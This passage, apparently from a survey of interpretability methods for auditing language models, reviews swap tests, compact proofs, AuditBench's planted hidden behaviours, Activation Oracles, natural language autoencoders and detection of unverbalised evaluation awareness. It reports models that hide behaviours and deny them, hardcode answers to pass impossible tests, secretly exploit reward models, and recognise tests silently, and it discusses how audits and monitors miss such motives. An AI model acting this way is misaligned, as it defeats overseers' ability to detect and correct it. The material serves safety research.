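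Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflect people's idea of harmful intent, which may differ slightly from the model's representation of it. An autoencoder that captured the model's version would score lower where the two differ. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse, which would be a better test of whether the summary is faithful.

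Other comparisons found similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding autoencoders to a set of standard detectors did not consistently improve performance. Smith and colleagues mention work on detecting deception in which linear probes also did better, and a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders did slightly better.

The dictionary did help the DeepMind team find a fault in their data. One of the best entries for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final detectors, and this correction probably helped the linear probe as well. Unlike a probe, a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to look for. The team decided to deprioritize research on sparse autoencoders but keep using them as a tool.

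### Swapping one value

Some summaries describe the steps of a calculation, so an investigator can test them one intermediate value at a time. Geiger and colleagues developed the theory behind such tests in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if making matching changes to both always has matching effects.

Take a network that adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. According to the summary, it first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. The summary also identifies the part of the activation that holds $S$. The test has three steps:

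1. Run the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and copy the part that is supposed to hold $S$. Its value should be 9.
2. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), where $S$ would normally be 3 and the output 6.
3. During this second run, overwrite $S$ with the copied value and let the network finish.

If the summary is right, the network adds the new $S$ to the old $c$ and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use that part of the activation, and 15 would suggest that the part carries the whole answer instead of $S$.

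An output of 12 is still weak evidence for this particular summary. The network might add $b$ and $c$ first, or $a$ and $c$, and because each source number is exactly 3 more than the base number, all three algorithms predict 12. A less regular source input, such as (10, 20, 30), tells them apart:

| First step | Value copied from (4, 5, 6) | Predicted output | Value copied from (10, 20, 30) | Predicted output |
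|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 9 | 12 | 30 | 33 |
| $b+c$ | 11 | 12 | 50 | 51 |
| $a+c$ | 10 | 12 | 40 | 42 |

Investigators therefore try many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a single intermediate value and a set $X$ of inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{x_b,\,x_s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\,\big],$$

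where $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's output on the base input $x_b$ after it receives the value from the source input $x_s$, and $A_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't.

Swaps can reveal differences between a network and an algorithm that ordinary testing can't. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right answer in all four cases. The algorithm proposed for it has two intermediate values. The four cases form 16 ordered pairs, and each pair allows one swap per intermediate value, for 32 swaps in total. The network's output differed from the algorithm's on six of them, giving an IIA of 26/32, or 81.25%. Extra training on the swaps raised this to 100% without changing any of the network's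 ordinary answers.

Swaps are also more informative than deletions, such as those in the J-space, because the algorithm predicts a specific new output rather than just some change. But IIA is another average. Geiger and colleagues note in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) that a perfect score is unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. If a summary scores 99%, the failures could be scattered at random or all occur when the network is in the state the auditor cares about. Looking at which swaps failed can help distinguish these cases.

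The test also requires a way to locate $S$. Networks rarely store a value in a single unit, so the investigator needs an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The investigator makes the swap in those coordinates, then uses $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into an activation. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, restricts $\phi$ to rotations. It starts with an initial rotation, performs swaps, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

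### Maps that can fit almost anything

Rotations are a choice, and the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test meaningless. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes every swap test on every network that meets five conditions:

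- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because each activation still identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can look up whatever value the algorithm would have computed. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore computes the algorithm itself, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

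The third condition can fail in theory for language models, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map from a limited number of examples. But the experiments show that training can often find one. One task is to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. Using flexible maps, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it well to small trained models that can't do the task.

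When they trained the map on some names and tested it on others, however, the IIA was low. The map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the order. An auditor should therefore test on inputs that differ from the training inputs in the respects that matter, rather than only on a random tenth held out from the same data.

One response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score for linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task. A flexible map scored close to 100% even before training, so an auditor who uses one risks finding something that isn't there. These results suggest that linear maps are the better instrument, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Some networks also store information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. The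 researchers advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, the auditor has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) answers differently. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but argues that not all of them are good explanations. A good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a network checks whether a price lies between two numbers, an explanation found with prices in one currency should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira. The paper cites evidence that values located with linear maps help predict behaviour on variants like this. This is probably the right standard for safety, since an auditor wants to know about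 situations that nobody has tested.

### False matches with simple maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the maps doesn't solve the whole problem, because even linear maps can make a network appear to use information that it ignores. For example, English verbs depend on the subject's number but not its grammatical gender, so a language model should write "is" after both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". A summary that claims the model chooses "is" or "are" by gender is false.

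Suppose that an activation has an entry $g$, which is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and that later layers ignore it. Another entry, $n$, controls the verb: the model writes "is" if $n$ is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ in both sentences. Now choose rotated coordinates, $g+n$ and $g-n$, and swap only the first:

| | $g$ | $n$ | $g+n$ | $g-n$ | Verb |
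|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: man | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
| Source: woman | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

Copying the "gender" coordinate from the woman's sentence changes the verb to "are", as the false summary predicts. This happens because the map has mixed a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

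In this small example, an auditor can notice the mistake in two ways. First, changing $g$ alone has no effect on the verb. Second, a swap between two sentences about women leaves the verb as "is", although the false rule predicts "are". The test set should therefore include pairs for which the swap ought to change nothing. In a real model, the components are harder to separate. Sutter and colleagues found such false matches in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful summary must pass swap tests, but that passing them doesn't prove a summary is faithful.

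### Several explanations that all pass

A network can match more than one algorithm even without any trick in the map. Suppose the adding network has three hidden units that store $a$, $b$ and $c$, and an output that adds them. Swapping the first two units has exactly the effect that "compute $a+b$, then add $c$" predicts, and swapping the last two has exactly the effect that "compute $b+c$, then add $a$" predicts, so both summaries score 100% on every swap.

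Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning a subset of its units and connections, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, where an interpretation assigns every unit a logical operation such as "and" or "or".

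They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched. Both algorithms had perfect matches, at 159 different locations in total. Most of the resulting explanations contradict each other about how the network works or where it performs a step.

The problem was worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations rose from 8 to about 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation still didn't narrow them to one. Training a network on several logical operations at once left fewer explanations, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but still more than one.

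These networks are tiny and have few distinct inputs, so a larger task might rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. This suggests that using a larger network and realistic data doesn't remove the problem, although nobody can count all the explanations for a language model.

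Whether it matters which summary is used depends on the query. If each input to the adding network is at most 30, both summaries correctly imply that the output is at most 90, so a regulator who needs only that limit can use either. But someone who wants to monitor or suppress an intermediate value has to know which values exist and where the network represents them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a value is represented. Settling on one algorithm doesn't determine the location either, because several alignment maps can connect the same algorithm to the same network (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026).

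An auditor who has one explanation that passes the tests should look for another that also passes but gives a different answer to the safety question. If the auditor finds one, the tests so far can't settle the question, but an input on which the two explanations make different predictions would be a good next test.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Swap tests cover only the inputs tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs.

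They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each position in the input gets. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers worked out from the models' parameters that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

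A proof in their method has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a particular calculation on the weights never gives a figure higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is the result of running that calculation on the trained model. If $C$ is the calculation and $M$ the model, the guarantee is

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M.$$

The explanation helps the researchers choose a quick calculation that gives a high figure. If the explanation is wrong, the figure will be low but still a true lower limit. This is an advantage over swap tests, where a wrong explanation can get a perfect score.

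To keep the limit valid, the calculation has to use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose that on some input the explained part of the network favours the right answer by 5 points, and the unexplained parts can shift the result by at most 3. The network must be right, so the input counts towards the limit. If the unexplained parts could shift the result by 6, the input is counted as wrong, though the network may well get it right. Interval proofs treat whatever they don't track the same way, but they usually follow the network's architecture rather than an explanation of what it learned.

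Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways to build a proof. Some of them show how the guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter:

| Proof | How it works | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separates the paths through the network and checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
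| Sub-cubic | Also uses the fact that larger numbers get more weight | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder limits on sums | As above | 2 million | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof needs no understanding of the network, but it must check every input. With four numbers there are $64^4$ inputs, nearly 17 million, and with ten there would be about $10^{18}$. The cubic proof avoids this growth by using a mathematical property of attention. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on the full input. This cut the computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

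The last two rows of the table show that using the explanation well can matter as much as the amount of computation. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two parts, $f = -y$ and $g = y + z$, where $y$ is either 0 or 10 and $z$ is either −1 or 1. The true minimum of the sum is −1, because the $y$ terms cancel. Minimizing each part separately gives −10 and −1, which total −11, because it assumes that $y$ is 10 in the first part and 0 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $y$, into the first part. The first part is then always 0 and the second is at least −1, so the limit equals the true minimum. Choosing this move requires knowing that $g$ depends mostly on $y$, and in the transformers that knowledge came from the explanation.

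Researchers can also use the guarantees to grade explanations. Part of the explanation is that the head's preference for larger numbers has a very simple mathematical form, called rank one. This is closer to the truth in some of the 151 models than in others, and the guarantee tended to be higher where it was closer, even for proofs of the same length. A researcher with two competing explanations could compare the guarantees they support using equally long proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because explanations that are both accurate and simple score higher.

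A lower limit on accuracy proves that a model never makes a mistake only if the limit is higher than $1 - 1/64^4$, or about 99.999994%. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of the inputs unsettled, almost 800,000, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The method also works for scores other than accuracy, so in principle it could bound how often a model does something dangerous, but this would require an exact formula for "dangerous" and for how likely each input is.

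The biggest obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small unexplained errors add up. If 100 components each have an error of at most 0.01, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically no more than about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices in the transformers separately before multiplying them, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a trained network.

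Gross and colleagues checked the approach on another 604 models that pick the largest of a different number of inputs. All the models lack standard components of language models, such as the layers that process each token separately after attention. *Evaluating Explanations* lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. A proof of this kind for a full-sized language model would still have to deal with the accumulating errors. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. This would give much tighter limits but no guarantees, and an attacker searching for a harmful input would look for cases where the errors combine in an atypical way.

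## How often audits find planted behaviour, and what a clean result is worth

Researchers can measure how often investigations that rely on a summary reach the right answer by running them on models with planted behaviour, as long as the investigators don't know what was planted. Swap tests and proofs only check whether the summary matches the network.

### The AuditBench models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing audits. Each is a copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only under particular conditions. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when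 it discusses policy.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4 as having it. Many then confessed to it when asked directly, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers trained them not to. Half of each group received only good answers to imitate (supervised finetuning). The other half also received confessions as examples to avoid, using a method called KTO, and confessed least.

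The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most runs it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to name ten possible behaviours, and the run counts as a success if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for 896 runs per tool.

This scoring is generous because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. An agent that must name ten behaviours would also name ten for a model with no planted behaviour, so the success rates measure misses but not false alarms.

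### Limited vocabularies against free text and plain questions

Several of the tools never look inside the network:

| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Varied text completion | The model continues many raw texts, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Varied user turns | The model writes the user's message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Varied prefills | The model continues answers whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
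| Petri | The agent reads 50 earlier test conversations, or summaries of them | 30.9% |

For each of the three best tools, a second language model writes up to 100 different prompts and the agent receives all the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone (34.5–35.0%). The variety of the prompts evidently mattered more than the technique.

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder, which have limited vocabularies, gave little benefit on any type of model. For both, the agent received readouts from 50 fixed prompts, with noise filtered out of the readouts. Activation Oracles, which answer in free text, did better and beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens's poor result may not apply to the Jacobian lens, which AuditBench doesn't include, because the Jacobian lens showed traces of a hidden objective where the logit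 lens showed none.

The five tools that use activations helped on some models and hurt on others:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average success with the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone |
| Conversations | Supervised | Within a point of chat alone |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points below chat alone |

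Honesty steering, which adds a vector meant to make the model's answers more honest, lowers these averages because its success rate was only 22.3% overall. In the first row of the table it was 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. That is an improvement, but still far below the 86.6% that varied text completion reached on the same models.

The sparse autoencoder's concept dictionary did help in one case. On a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the dictionary. Active concepts about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, it found the behaviour in 14 runs with Activation Oracles and in 15 with each of two prompt-only tools.

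This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools. All 12 had received the supervised version of the training against confession, so the tuning may explain some of the drop on KTO models.

### Why a good clue may not lead to the answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce relevant evidence without helping the agent. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed active concepts about the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are closely related to this behaviour. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the hardcoding.

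The agent had to infer "cheats on tests" from the words "programming competitions" in that readout, which also fit many other hypotheses. Someone who already knows the answer would probably still call the readout a success.

A tool can also distract the agent from something it would otherwise have found. Under honesty steering, models often reported misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Agents with Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own.

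The measured rates therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, or a patient person, might learn more from the same concept list. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool presents its results may matter less as agents improve.

### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a reader that answers any question about an activation in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on LatentQA in *Activation Oracles* but trained their readers on more varied data, about a million examples. Some examples are questions about hidden instructions, some are yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and in the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the activation.

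The oracle is a finetuned copy of the subject network, or of the model from which somebody finetuned the subject network. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after an early layer, the researchers add the subject network's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Dividing by $\lVert v\rVert$ removes the activation's length, so the oracle receives only its direction. It therefore cannot distinguish activations that differ only in length, whatever question it is asked.

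In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method, which was based on the logit lens. In another, the model followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for a logit lens method. The oracle answers in free text and the logit lens in a limited vocabulary, so both tests compare the two formats directly, and free text did better in each. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

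Karvonen and colleagues also used oracles to audit six models that had learned to give harmful advice, for example about money or medicine. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after finetuning, and an agent formed a hypothesis from the oracle's answers. On average the agent scored two out of five, which means it identified the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, but not that anything was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved well outside their narrow subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

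The oracle's mistakes are hard to spot because it usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence. An oracle that names a secret word every time and is right 21% of the time is wrong in the other 79% of cases, and the wording of its answers doesn't show which ones are right. Karvonen and colleagues list frequent wrong guesses and poor calibration among the main limitations.

### A reader that learns to leave a word out

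Training the oracle on the suspect model's own activations might seem an obvious improvement. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested this with 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, each hiding one of five words. The oracles trained on a model that hid the word were much worse at reporting it:

| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
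|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave hints and had learned only the word game. Models that refused to discuss the secret were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller.

A linear probe could detect the hidden word inside the oracle even when the oracle didn't say it, so the oracle had the information but failed to turn it into an answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it affected all the training activations but was never part of a correct answer. An auditor should therefore prefer an oracle trained on an earlier, clean version of the model, if one exists.

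The success rate in the same kind of game was 21% in Karvonen and colleagues' tests and 94% here. The studies used different models, different word lists and activations from different parts of the conversation. The rate in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another, even when the task looks the same.

### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor who uses an oracle has to think of the right question. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by describing whatever it can in an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the subject network together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor $R$, has to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces

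$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The finished autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations. This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To make it readable, the researchers first train both copies on Claude's summaries of the passages that produced the activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the model in the Jacobian lens tests, secretly tries to please reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder's vocabulary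 had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that explained the habit.

The improvement is large, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. Results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network covered individual habits but never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about reward models, a plain text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

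The verbaliser was also a copy of the misaligned model, so what it wrote about reward models could have come from its own parameters rather than from the activation. This hardly matters for the audit, because the knowledge is in the model either way, but it weakens the claim that the description shows what the model was representing at that moment.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these autoencoders before it released Claude Opus 4.6 to investigate behaviour that nobody had planted. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, as in the Russian conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

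This pattern suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is the strongest kind of support for a readout, because the evidence does not depend on the autoencoder.

In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool returned its result, and a separate analysis of which internal features influenced the output supported this. Words about deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

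Anthropic's researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned an evaluation. They report that this method flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of conversations in a test for destructive actions, where the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged fewer than 1% of real conversations with users.

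These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. Suppose that one description in 1,000 mentions an evaluation by mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake in 50 is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%,$$

and with 500 tokens it would be about 39%. The low rate on real conversations shows that mistakes were rarer than this on ordinary text, though they may be more common on text that looks like an exam. The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer conversations than those in which the model openly wrote that it was being tested, because 50 tokens can easily skip the relevant sentence.

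Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the flagged share fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests. When they added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations, the flagged share rose in all six tests.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about the general theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. An auditor can check these claims against the text, but has no similar check for a claim about what the model was thinking.

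Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because true claims recur more often. On average, deleting true claims from a description also damages the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but because this holds only on average, it is a weak test of any single claim.

The starting summaries have a lasting effect, though later training can remove parts of them. In 2026, researchers trained small autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and varied the starting summaries, which Claude wrote. When Claude ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, later training removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because words that never vary carry no information about the activation.

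Claude was then told to write summaries that were as false as possible. An autoencoder that started from these summaries explained 68% of the variance, nearly as much as the 70% explained by one that started from honest summaries. Only 0.7% of its claims were true, compared with 7.6% for the other, whose share of true claims had fallen from 21% during training. A false description can apparently carry enough information to rebuild an activation, perhaps because its last paragraph still quotes the final word correctly. An autoencoder trained on the last paragraph alone explained 67% of the variance.

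These models were small and trained on little data. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder is far more accurate, but its reconstruction score is lower than theirs, at about 61%, so an auditor can't use the score to judge whether the descriptions are true.

The Carthage result also suggests how an audit could miss a hidden motive. If the motive affected every activation equally, the reconstructor could add its effect each time without any mention of it in the text, so describing it would not improve the reconstruction. The Haiku 3.5 audit shows that this doesn't always happen, but nobody seems to have tested a motive that never varies.

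### A test model that marks when it recognises a test

There is no record of whether Opus 4.6 recognised a given test, so the flagged percentages can't be checked. This matters more now because models may say less about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that, when asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

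In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model further to discourage it from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. The sign gives each conversation the missing label, which a tool can try to predict from activations recorded before the sign appears.

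The label depends on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the system prompt said this was an evaluation. When the prompt said it was not, the rate stayed below 1% on every benchmark tested.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried linear probes, the Jacobian lens and an Activation Oracle. They built all three from the original model, so none had any information about the sign. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance, for the best version of each method just before the model starts its reasoning:

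| Conversations | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user chats | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench, for studying test recognition | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers, for studying test recognition | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

No method worked reliably across the four sets. The BBH scores are weak evidence, because the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.97. Without BBH, the median is 0.66 for the Jacobian lens, 0.56 for the oracle and 0.53 for the probe. Even these may be too high, because the researchers used the results to choose the best of ten probes and the best of 22 ways to score the lens.

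However, the label also has gaps. The sign follows cues that a question comes from an exam, such as a fixed answer format, but not suspicion about why someone is asking. In simulated office tasks like the blackmail test, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the model was explicitly told it was being evaluated. If the model recognised some tests without producing the sign, a tool that correctly detected this would have been marked wrong. The study also used only one model and didn't include natural language autoencoders.

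### What a clean result is worth

A success rate doesn't tell an auditor how likely a particular model is to have a problem. That also depends on how often the tool raises false alarms and how common the problem is. Suppose that one model in ten has the problem, and that a tool finds 60% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Alarm | Clean result | Total |
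|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the problem | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model is sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Among the 850 models with a clean result, 40 have the problem, or about 4.7%, so a clean result roughly halves the probability from its original 10%. Among the 150 alarms, 60 are real, so an alarm raises the probability to 40%. Although the tool correctly clears 90% of sound models, more than half of its alarms are false because sound models are so much more common.

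In general, let $\pi$ be the share of models with the problem, $s$ the share of real problems that the tool finds, and $f$ the share of sound models that set off an alarm. Then

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

With $\pi$ and $f$ both still at 10%, success rates from real audits give very different results:

| Share of problems found | Where the rate comes from | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
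|---|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | Varied text completion on the easiest AuditBench models | 1.6% | 49% |
| 22.2% | Average tool on the hardest AuditBench models | 8.8% | 20% |
| 15% | Natural language autoencoder on the Haiku 3.5 model | 9.5% | 14% |

With the two lower rates, a clean result barely changes the auditor's estimate of whether the model has a planted behaviour. The calculation is a rough guide, because it assumes a false-alarm rate and because the AuditBench agent had to name ten behaviours every time, so it could never report a clean result.

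An average rate can also hide large differences between problems. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. On the same assumptions, a clean result would lower the probability of the first problem from 10% to 0.8%, but would lower the probability of the second only to 8.3%. An auditor should therefore say which problems a clean result covers.

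A second audit helps only if it can find what the first missed. If two audits with a 60% success rate were independent, a second clean result would lower the probability of a problem from 4.7% to 2.1%. If both rely on a concept dictionary with no entry for the problem, the probability stays at 4.7%. Switching tools is often better. With Petri's summaries, the AuditBench agent found the tendency to agree with users in 41 of 64 runs, but the concern for animals in only 37.

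Direct testing of the model's behaviour has a similar limit. Suppose that an investigator draws 300 conversations independently at random and the model fails in none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%,$$

so the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a million conversations, that would still allow up to 10,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the investigator would need about three million conversations without a failure.

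The limit applies only to the kind of conversation the investigator sampled. A rare trigger phrase will probably not appear among the 300, and if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result applies only to its behaviour in tests. If the 300 are versions of ten scenarios, they are not 300 independent trials, since all versions of a scenario may succeed or fail together.

### From planted behaviour to natural behaviour

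Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow finetuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a tendency that develops over months of varied training may be more spread out. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by mixing ordinary conversations into the training of some test models, but they describe their tests as simplified and narrow.

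In AuditBench, text completion worked best on models that had learned from documents about their own behaviour, probably because a model that continues raw text may reproduce something like those documents. This advantage is artificial, since a model that learned to flatter because users rewarded it would have no such documents to reproduce.

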